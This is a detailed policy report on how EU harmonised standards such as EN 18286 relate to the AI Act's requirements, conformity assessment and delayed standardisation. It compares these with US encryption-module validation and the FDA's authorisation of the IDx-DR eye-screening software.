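The annex heading refers to the Act's "essential requirements", which the draft places in Chapter III, Section 2. Of the provisions listed as covered, only Article 11 belongs to that section. The others impose duties on the provider, so a company can meet the whole standard without gaining any presumption that its software is accurate enough.

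The omission of Article 17(2) matters most to small companies. The Act allows them to adapt their quality management to their size as long as they keep the required rigour and level of protection. The draft's introduction mentions this flexibility, but a company with five employees could not cite the standard as proof that its simpler procedures are sufficient.

EN 18286 gives providers a much clearer account of what Article 17 requires, but it leaves most of the requirements for the AI system itself to the other standards in the series. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

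### A careful company with a poor product

Suppose the X-ray company decides that its software must catch at least 80 percent of urgent cases. It documents its reasons, tests the software on 1,000 urgent images and finds that it catches 830. It states this figure in the instructions, sets up monitoring and starts selling. A hospital with 40 urgent X-rays a day could expect the software to put about seven of them in the routine pile.

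This company could well obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it set an objective, achieved it and followed its own procedures. An auditor who thought 80 percent was too low could question the risk assessment behind it, but the standard contains no figure to compare with the company's.

An auditor using EN 18286 would have better grounds to object. Under the draft, the company's requirements must cover the applicable law, including the appropriate level of accuracy required by the Act. A quality management system also counts as effective only if the AI systems within it align with the standard's requirements, including the protection of health and safety. The auditor could argue that a limit of 80 percent does not meet these conditions, but the company could reply that a radiologist still reads every image and the software only changes the order. Without a stated minimum for this kind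 of software, whether the company conforms would depend on the auditor.

Even if the company's quality management system conforms, its software may still be illegal. The company would have shown that it meets Article 17, on quality management, but not Article 15, on accuracy. The assessment for products such as medical devices is meant to cover both. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act Webinar* (2026) lists three parts: assessment and surveillance of the quality management system, review of the technical documentation, and verification of the AI models and datasets. In the second and third parts, the assessor can reject software that misses 17 percent of urgent cases.

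Suppose a competitor sets its limit at 95 percent, measures 93 percent and sells the software anyway. Its product is considerably better, but the competitor has broken its own acceptance rule, so an auditor would have to record a nonconformity. A hospital that bought only from certified companies might end up with the worse software. Over time, companies would also learn that setting modest targets makes audits easier.

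### Why anyone would regulate the process

There are still good reasons to set requirements for the organisation. A product test covers only the version tested, but a reliable procedure for testing each release and withdrawing bad ones also protects users of later versions. A standard for procedures also needs revising less often, because a requirement to investigate complaints, for example, applies equally to a small image classifier and a large language model.

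Process requirements also cover problems that a fixed test misses. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, the software may start to overlook fractures that it used to find. The test score remains 83 percent because the original test set contains no images from that scanner. The company can discover the fault by collecting reports from radiologists and looking for patterns, and it can act on the fault if somebody has the authority to stop sales. If nobody reads the complaints, the company may miss the fault even when the software has an excellent test score.

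ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, helped to write EN 18286 and supports it. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says the standard translates the law into practical, verifiable processes, and expects it to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The description of the standard is largely right, but the benefit to consumers depends on whether companies that adopt the processes make better products.

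Critics of management standards think that companies can satisfy auditors without managing risk effectively. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made an influential version of this argument. He described how organisations reshape their work to make it auditable, so that checking becomes a ritual that reassures people but reveals little. An AI company might, for example, hold monthly risk meetings and keep careful minutes, but never delay a release because of the risks discussed.

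An assessment of a manufacturer's quality system can fail to detect a non-compliant product, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. It filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel until French authorities stopped it in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a patient's case, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and neither inspected business records nor had the implants examined. The court held that the rules then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or examine devices unless it had evidence that a device might not comply.

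This was deliberate fraud, so we can infer little from it about honest companies with weak products. Product tests are also vulnerable to fraud. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. But auditors who had bought a few implants and analysed the gel would have had a good chance of catching the French manufacturer, and investigators caught Volkswagen after researchers measured its cars on ordinary roads. Auditors of a company that makes X-ray software could similarly get a copy from a hospital and run it on images the company has never seen.

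### Whether certification changes results

Evidence from older management standards is mixed but not discouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study did not measure whether their products had fewer defects, which is the outcome most relevant to AI. Better-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only partly correct for this.

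*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities with large air emissions and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than the others. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so this finding supports process requirements. However, the facilities were also subject to the Clean Air Act and had to report their toxic emissions publicly. The standard may have worked well because regulators and neighbours could already see the results. AI providers face much less scrutiny of this kind.

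In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a set of management principles that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. During the period they examined, the programme had no independent audits or real penalties, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

The auditor's incentives matter as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading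 complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to sell advice to their clients, but the clients still choose and pay them. Audits would also be harder to repeat than pollution measurements because they depend more on judgement.

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of this kind. A company that obtained a three-year certificate in early 2024 will not complete its first cycle until 2027. Researchers could eventually compare how many serious incidents certified and uncertified providers report, but providers with good monitoring find and report more of their failures, so the certified ones might look worse. Testing both groups' products on the same unseen data would be a fairer comparison.

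## How standards relate to legal requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both voluntary standards written by committees, but of the two, only EN 18286 gives providers that follow it a legal advantage under the AI Act. The difference comes from a procedure the EU has used since 1985 to connect standards with product law.

### From essential requirement to citation

Legislators begin with *essential requirements*, which describe in general terms what a product must achieve. For high-risk AI systems, these are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 15's requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" is typical. Before 1985, European legislators tried to agree on the technical details themselves, which could take many years for a single type of product. Under the New Approach, they leave the details to standards.

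The European Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request is a formal legal act with a deadline, and an organisation may decline it. The current request for AI covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the work to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft or vote. National bodies collect comments and vote on each draft during a public enquiry, and a second, formal vote normally follows.

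After CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the European Commission assesses it against a checklist. Reviewers check whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether the tests are reproducible and can show compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way. They also check that the requirements concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 hardly fits that last criterion, but the reviewers presumably made an allowance because Article 17 of the Act itself regulates the provider's organisation. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

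If the review is favourable, the European Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This citation creates the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

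### What the presumption does

Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system meeting a cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains in an online guide to AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

Suppose an inspector doubts the accuracy of software that ranks job applicants. Without a cited standard, the software company has to persuade the inspector that the measure and limit it chose provide an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the company has followed a cited standard on accuracy, the inspector has to show that the software breaks the law anyway. The inspector might find that the company ran the prescribed tests badly and so never met the standard, or that the software fails in some way the standard doesn't cover.

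The presumption of conformity is equally strong whether the standard is precise or loose. If the standard on accuracy lets each provider choose its own limit, a company that chooses a poor limit and documents it properly may still get the presumption. A lot therefore depends on how strictly the European Commission applies its checklist before citing a standard, because inspectors are in a weaker position to object afterwards.

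There is also some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity applies to EN 18286, the only standard cited so far. The 2024 text of Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements for the AI system in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, but EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17, which is in Section 3. The preamble to the 2026 law amending the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions a presumption covering the Act's "requirements or obligations", so legislators apparently saw no difficulty, but a court might look at the wording of Article 40 more closely.

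A provider may ignore the standards and show another way that its system complies with the legal requirements. This suits companies with unusual products, but they need to write their own justification for every requirement and cannot be sure that an authority will accept it.

### Common specifications

The European Commission can write the technical rules itself if the standards organisations do not produce suitable standards. Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications when those organisations have declined its request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no cited standard covers the subject and none is expected within a reasonable period.

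Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The European Commission must repeal common specifications when it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so one of the conditions for adopting common specifications is met. The European Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, because standards committees produce specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were deficient.

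The case for common specifications is that they would be free to read and could set limits that a committee of competitors is unlikely to agree on. The European Commission has already set error rates for the Entry/Exit System in a legal act. But that system has one purpose and one operator, and officials would find it much harder to choose an accuracy limit for every kind of recruitment software. Guidance would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

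### Who needs an outside assessor

Under Article 43, who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the kind of system and, for some kinds, on whether the provider has applied standards.

| Kind of high-risk system | Provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider has not fully applied them, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Notified body |
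| The other seven areas in Annex III, among them education, employment, credit, policing and border control | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in the product's own law | The same procedure, but the manufacturer loses any option to avoid a notified body by applying standards |

Annex III leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the airport's gate would not count as a high-risk biometric system, but a camera network that searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist would. If the police or immigration authorities will use the network, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

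Suppose one company sells the camera network to shopping centres, another sells recruitment software, and no standard on accuracy exists. (Other rules may forbid or restrict the camera network, but this example covers only the assessment.) The first company has to hire a notified body, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years.

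The recruitment company follows the procedure for internal control in Annex VI, which does not require anyone else to agree that the software's accuracy is "appropriate". The company checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the essential requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

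The AI Act therefore does not make standards a precondition for conformity assessment. Where they are missing, biometric providers need an outsider's judgement and most other providers in Annex III rely on their own. The notified body has no standard to work from either, so two of them could reach different verdicts on the same cameras, much like the two assessors at the airport gate. Its advantage is independence, and it can build up experience by seeing many products. A recruitment company sees only its own, and it has every reason to interpret the word generously. The main check on it is the risk that an authority will later disagree, which can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

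Self-assessment is common in EU product law and often works well. A manufacturer can assess its own office lamps because detailed standards set a maximum temperature for each part, and an inspector can buy a lamp and repeat the test. Legislators applied the same procedure to AI before comparable standards existed.

For biometric systems, standards can reduce outside scrutiny. Once the European Commission has cited standards for all the requirements, a provider that applies them in full may assess its own systems. That would be reasonable if the standards contained limits like FIDO's, since an independent assessor would have little left to decide. If the provider sets the limit, self-assessment is much less reasonable, because a notified body might have objected to a lenient one.

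A notified body must also be designated for the type of AI system it assesses. The European Parliament and Council introduced a list of codes for this in 2026. One set links AI to existing product laws, another covers biometric systems, and a third covers the underlying technology. None is specific to recruitment, credit or education, because notified bodies have no role there. Bodies already notified under product laws may, under certain conditions, assess AI in those products for 18 months after the amending law takes effect. This allows assessments to continue, but some of the assessors will be product specialists who have not yet shown that they are competent in AI.

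### How the standards fell behind

The European Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the drafters were working from a proposal that legislators were still changing. The deadline was April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

About a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

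In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith points to the size of JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and to its duty to seek consensus. Smith adds that the EU wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This second reason is more serious for anyone who wants standards before assessment, because even a smaller, faster committee cannot write down good practice that nobody has yet developed.

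In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry would skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS.

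If a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Even if a consumer group finds a real flaw in the draft, the flawed version could be published, cited and given the presumption of conformity while the committee works on the correction.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems in Annex III and a year later to AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of support such as harmonised standards, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The rules would apply to the Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support existed, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. They would apply to AI in regulated products twelve months after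 the confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

This came close to writing the standards-first view into law. That view is appealing because it seems fair not to make a company obey a rule before it can find out how. But companies could not have planned for a date that depended on a committee's progress. Such a date would also have given them a reason to draft the standards slowly, since many of the experts on JTC 21 work for businesses the Act will regulate.

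The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, applies the rules from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These were the latest dates possible under the proposal, but the rules will apply then even if standards are still missing. In the preamble, the Parliament and the Council give late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement, and ask the European Commission to have support ready in time.

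For some products, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. If a company sells the first copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment. A competitor that enters the market in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the software's design. Most software changes often, so many exemptions will probably be short, but a company might postpone an improvement to keep its exemption.

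The same regulation removes machinery, including the warehouse's driverless forklift trucks, from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under that law, truck makers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

### Where the ten requested standards stand

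Only one of the ten subjects has a cited standard, EN 18286, which was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, lists the rest as under development. The table shows their status in early December 2026, using document numbers from Portail Qualité and dates from standards catalogues.

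| Requested subject | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
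| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4, with prEN 18281 on computer vision | Work on Part 4 began 4 August 2026; prEN 18281 planned for March 2027 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Work began 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

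The planned dates may not be reliable. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging draft was due to reach enquiry by February 2025, so it was more than 15 months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft was about eight months late. The planned dates for risk management, logging and computer vision also fall after the June 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so the European Commission may have to extend the request.

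The remaining steps, from enquiry to citation, may take about a year, as they did for EN 18286, whose enquiry opened in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, a standard on accuracy would need to begin its enquiry around now for the European Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. The drafters can reuse the earlier joint draft on accuracy and robustness, but even a citation in November 2027 would leave providers only a few weeks to apply the standard.

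For the most technical requirements, many providers will probably have to prepare their first assessments from the text of the Act and draft standards. A draft can be a sensible guide, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Whether a standard is law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice deal with the legal nature of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose after the floors of a Dublin youth centre heaved and cracked. The builder sued the supplier of the crushed rock beneath them, blaming the rock's pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Their contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard.

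The Court of Justice could answer only if the standard was part of EU law. The Court held that it was, even though a private body had written it and following it was voluntary. The European Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference, and the publication had legal effects. The Court also held that the presumption helps a product to circulate in the EU's market but did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock's quality was good enough under the contract. A hospital that bought poor X-ray software could similarly sue the supplier even if the software met every cited standard.

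After the judgment, the European Commission tightened its checks and began publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Manufacturers' associations have complained that the stricter checks slow down citations, but careful review is hard to avoid if a committee's text will have legal effects.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations, the American Public.Resource.Org, which publishes legal texts online, and the Irish Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, which sell their documents. The Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this public interest overrides the commercial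 one. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay confidential. EN 18286 has been within the scope of the judgment since October 2026, but prEN 18228 is still a draft and is not covered. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of that draft from €173.40. This is negligible for a large provider but might matter to a rejected job applicant who wants to know how companies will judge acceptable risk.

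Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that outsiders cannot see whom its experts represent. The European Commission replied that, according to a survey within the committee, more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities and universities. It also said that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, decision of 25 November 2026). Secrecy matters more when a standard goes beyond technical detail to questions such as how much interference with people's rights is acceptable.

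### How American agencies use standards

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act and no general system for presuming that a product complies with the law if it meets a standard. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

An agency can *incorporate a standard by reference*, which means naming it in a regulation so that its text becomes binding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, has incorporated large parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels. A power company that departs from those parts without permission breaks the law, no matter how safe its design is. Under the EU's approach, the company could try to prove that its design was equally safe.

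A regulation that incorporates a standard adopts only the edition it names, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Some American rules still refer to editions that are decades old, and a delay that long would be a serious drawback for tests of AI systems.

An agency can also *recognise* a standard without making it compulsory. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer may declare that it has met one instead of submitting all the underlying test data. Recognition resembles citation in the Official Journal, but where a device needs the agency's authorisation, officials still decide whether it may be sold, so a weak standard does less damage.

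American agencies usually choose from existing standards, while EU legislators set requirements and then request standards to match. An American regulation is therefore less likely to come into force before its standard is ready, but an agency may not regulate at all if no suitable standard exists. The EU's approach at least gives providers a duty and drafters a deadline, though the drafters may miss it.

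Some American states use liability rules to reward companies that follow a standard. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance rather than a checklist of requirements, so a court may have trouble deciding what counts as substantial compliance.

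Public.Resource.Org has also been involved in litigation over access to standards in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the organisation could post free online copies of standards incorporated into law, because this was fair use. The standards bodies kept their copyright. Both courts gave the public more access, but the US court relied on an exception to copyright, while the other relied on the right to see official documents.

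### What trade law prefers

Technical rules can also keep out foreign products, and the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how governments write them. Article 2.8 requires members to base technical regulations, wherever appropriate, on product requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". For example, requiring border gates to use a particular camera would favour its manufacturer, while a limit on false accepts lets a foreign manufacturer with an unusual design compete. The agreement's code of practice for standards bodies contains the same provision.

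Governments must also use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. If a rule pursues such an objective and follows an international standard, other governments must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise. This puts some pressure on the EU to adopt ISO and IEC standards. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the Act. Under the agreement, the EU would have to argue that the international standard was inappropriate. It has a good argument, but companies that sell worldwide now have two management standards to follow.

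The agreement covers trade in goods, so it clearly applies to a gate or a forklift truck with AI inside. But a recruitment system that employers use over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO has different and looser rules. Article 2.8 favours performance requirements but does not specify how precise they must be, so a government could comply by demanding an "appropriate level of accuracy".

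## Three regimes that already assess software and AI

Public authorities were deciding whether particular software was good enough to use before the AI Act. The United States and Canada validate encryption products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI that screens for eye disease, and countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle rules approve self-driving cars. Like biometric certification, these regimes regularly produce decisions, but they differ in how fully their requirements were written down before the first decision.

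### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and protects the keys. It may be a chip, a plug-in card or a software library. It does not have to contain AI, but its assessment follows written standards unusually closely.

US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the authorities treat data encrypted by any other module as unprotected plaintext. Excellent encryption software therefore counts as no encryption if its maker never applied for validation.

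The requirements come from FIPS 140-3, a federal standard published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It covers eleven areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests, and defines four security levels, so a buyer can require more of a device in an unprotected location than of one in a guarded building. The document is only a few pages long and adopts the requirements of ISO/IEC 19790 and the test methods of ISO/IEC 24759, both international standards. NIST publishes its amendments in a separate series, and the programme's rules are in a management manual. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains how these documents fit together. The arrangement closely matches ISO/IEC's advice to keep requirements, test methods and scheme rules separate.

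ISO/IEC 24759 turns each requirement into an *assertion* that must hold, the *vendor evidence* that the manufacturer must supply, and the *test evidence* that the laboratory must obtain. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2026) gives examples. For one requirement on secret keys and similar data, the tester enters a key in a role that has permission to do so, then tries again in a role without permission and verifies that the module refuses. In another step, the tester must confirm that the module stops sending out data when it is in an error state. If a manufacturer's explanation leaves any doubt, the tester must ask for more information, because the manufacturer has the burden of proof.

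Most of these steps have a yes-or-no answer, so the standard needs no percentage limits and no decision rule to allow for chance. For a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm also has only one correct output, so NIST's server can send a manufacturer thousands of inputs and check the answers automatically. This regime is precise partly because the correct answers can be computed, which is not true for most AI systems. Nobody can test X-ray software this way, for example, because there is no formula for the correct reading of an X-ray.

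Even here, the authorities do not enforce the whole standard. The main technical change in FIPS 140-3 was a set of requirements on non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key by measuring how much power a chip uses. Celi and colleagues list these requirements as not yet enforced, so a manufacturer can obtain a FIPS 140-3 validation for a product without having it checked against them.

The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to do the tests. The laboratory sends its report to the validation programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers read the report, send back questions and issue the validation if the answers satisfy them. NIST's *Caveats* shows that they may attach warnings to it. For example, if a module may generate keys that are weaker than they look because too little randomness went into them, the certificate must include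 a warning for the buyer.

NIST says that conformance does not ensure that a module is secure. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library on widely used Infineon chips generated keys that an attacker could break. Some affected products had FIPS validations. The laboratories had done the checks the standard required, but those checks did not cover this weakness.

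### What the queue costs

Validation is slow despite its precise test steps. In early 2026, the latest 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). A developer that released a new AI model every month would replace the tested model eleven times in that period. However, the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, even though the NIST laboratory responsible for the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year.

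Most of the delay can be waiting time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* traces an Amazon security module that spent 377 days on the government's list: 329 waiting for a reviewer, 25 in review, and 23 in questions and answers. More reviewers could have saved most of this time, but clearer requirements would have saved little.

According to FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, 285 modules were in review and another 234 were in laboratory testing in July 2026. On 24 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 182 in the government's part of the process. If the two counts are comparable, the review queue shrank by about a third in four months.

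NIST reduced the backlog partly by reviewing less. Since June 2024 it has offered *interim validations* for modules submitted before 2024. A laboratory has fully tested these modules, but the government checks the report only for completeness, and the validation lasts two years instead of five. This is reasonable if the laboratories are reliable, but it gives the authorities less opportunity to find out whether they are.

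The queue became a bigger problem in September 2026, when NIST moved all validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. A cloud company whose replacement module was still in the queue could switch to someone else's validated module, keep its old one, or install the new one before it was validated. FedRAMP requires companies that choose either of the last two options to record the choice as a vulnerability, and declines to advise them on which to choose.

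Security fixes create a similar dilemma. A validation covers only the tested version, so a patched module is unvalidated even if the patch closes a dangerous hole. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) recommends installing the patch first and then validating the new version through an expedited procedure. This advice is sensible, but until the new version is validated, an agency that follows it is using encryption that counts as no encryption under the rules.

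NIST hopes to reduce validation time to days by automating the process. In the experimental system that Celi and colleagues describe, manufacturers enter documentation in a fixed format, and software checks that every required item is present. For some requirements, a reference to the right information is enough to pass automatically, and later tests have to establish whether the information is true. Tests that involve operating the module are the hardest to automate. AI assessors would probably face similar difficulties, because software can easily confirm that a risk assessment exists but has more trouble judging its quality.

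NIST has kept the regime current while rarely rewriting its main standard. Eighteen years passed between FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3, partly because the parties could not agree on a revision. In the meantime cryptographers broke or weakened several algorithms, but the lists of approved algorithms were in documents that NIST could change separately.

References between documents have still caused some confusion. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759, then adds that the latest edition applies. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is a new edition of the test standard, but the overview on NIST's website, updated that November, still listed the older editions. A manufacturer reading only the federal standard could reasonably prepare for the wrong tests.

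### An AI system that screens for eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many patients never have the eye examinations that would catch the damage in time. IDx-DR is software that screens for this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018.

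No standard specified how accurate such software had to be, so its developer, IDx, set its own thresholds before running a trial. They were 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software refers) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software clears). IDx also froze the software before the trial so that its developers could not adjust it to the participants. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues reported the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018.

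The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse the results of 819. An independent reading centre, using more detailed images than the software received, found more than mild disease in 198 of them. The software referred 173 of these 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621. These raw figures give a sensitivity of about 87 percent and a specificity of 89.5 percent, roughly what the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported. Because the researchers had deliberately recruited extra patients likely to have the disease, they corrected the figures to 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity.

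Both results exceeded the limits, but here too the outcome depended on the decision rule. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. If the rule had required the lower end of the interval to reach 85 percent, IDx-DR would have failed. To pass under that rule with the same measured sensitivity, the trial would have needed about 900 patients with the disease instead of 198, or roughly 3,700 participants in all. A stricter rule could have delayed a useful product for years or made the trial too expensive for a small company.

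The assessment was also narrow in scope. The authorisation covered the software only when used with one model of camera and for adults with diabetes. A clinic with a different camera could not assume that the results applied.

### How one decision binds later devices

Most new moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR had no suitable predecessor, so the company used the *de novo* procedure for new types of device. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that the decision created a new regulatory class, in which manufacturers could compare later devices with IDx-DR. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the class as software that uses an adaptive algorithm to screen images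 for retinal disease.

Every device in the class must satisfy *special controls*, which the FDA wrote into federal regulations. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces them. The manufacturer must analyse the hazards and document the algorithm. It must test sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, give a confidence interval for each, and study how much results vary between users and between cameras. If it uses several images from one patient, it must justify any assumption that they are independent. It must also train users and test whether the training works.

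These controls cover much of the checklist for the airport's gate, including points the European drafts leave out. But they set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the manufacturer and the agency have to settle those limits again for each device.

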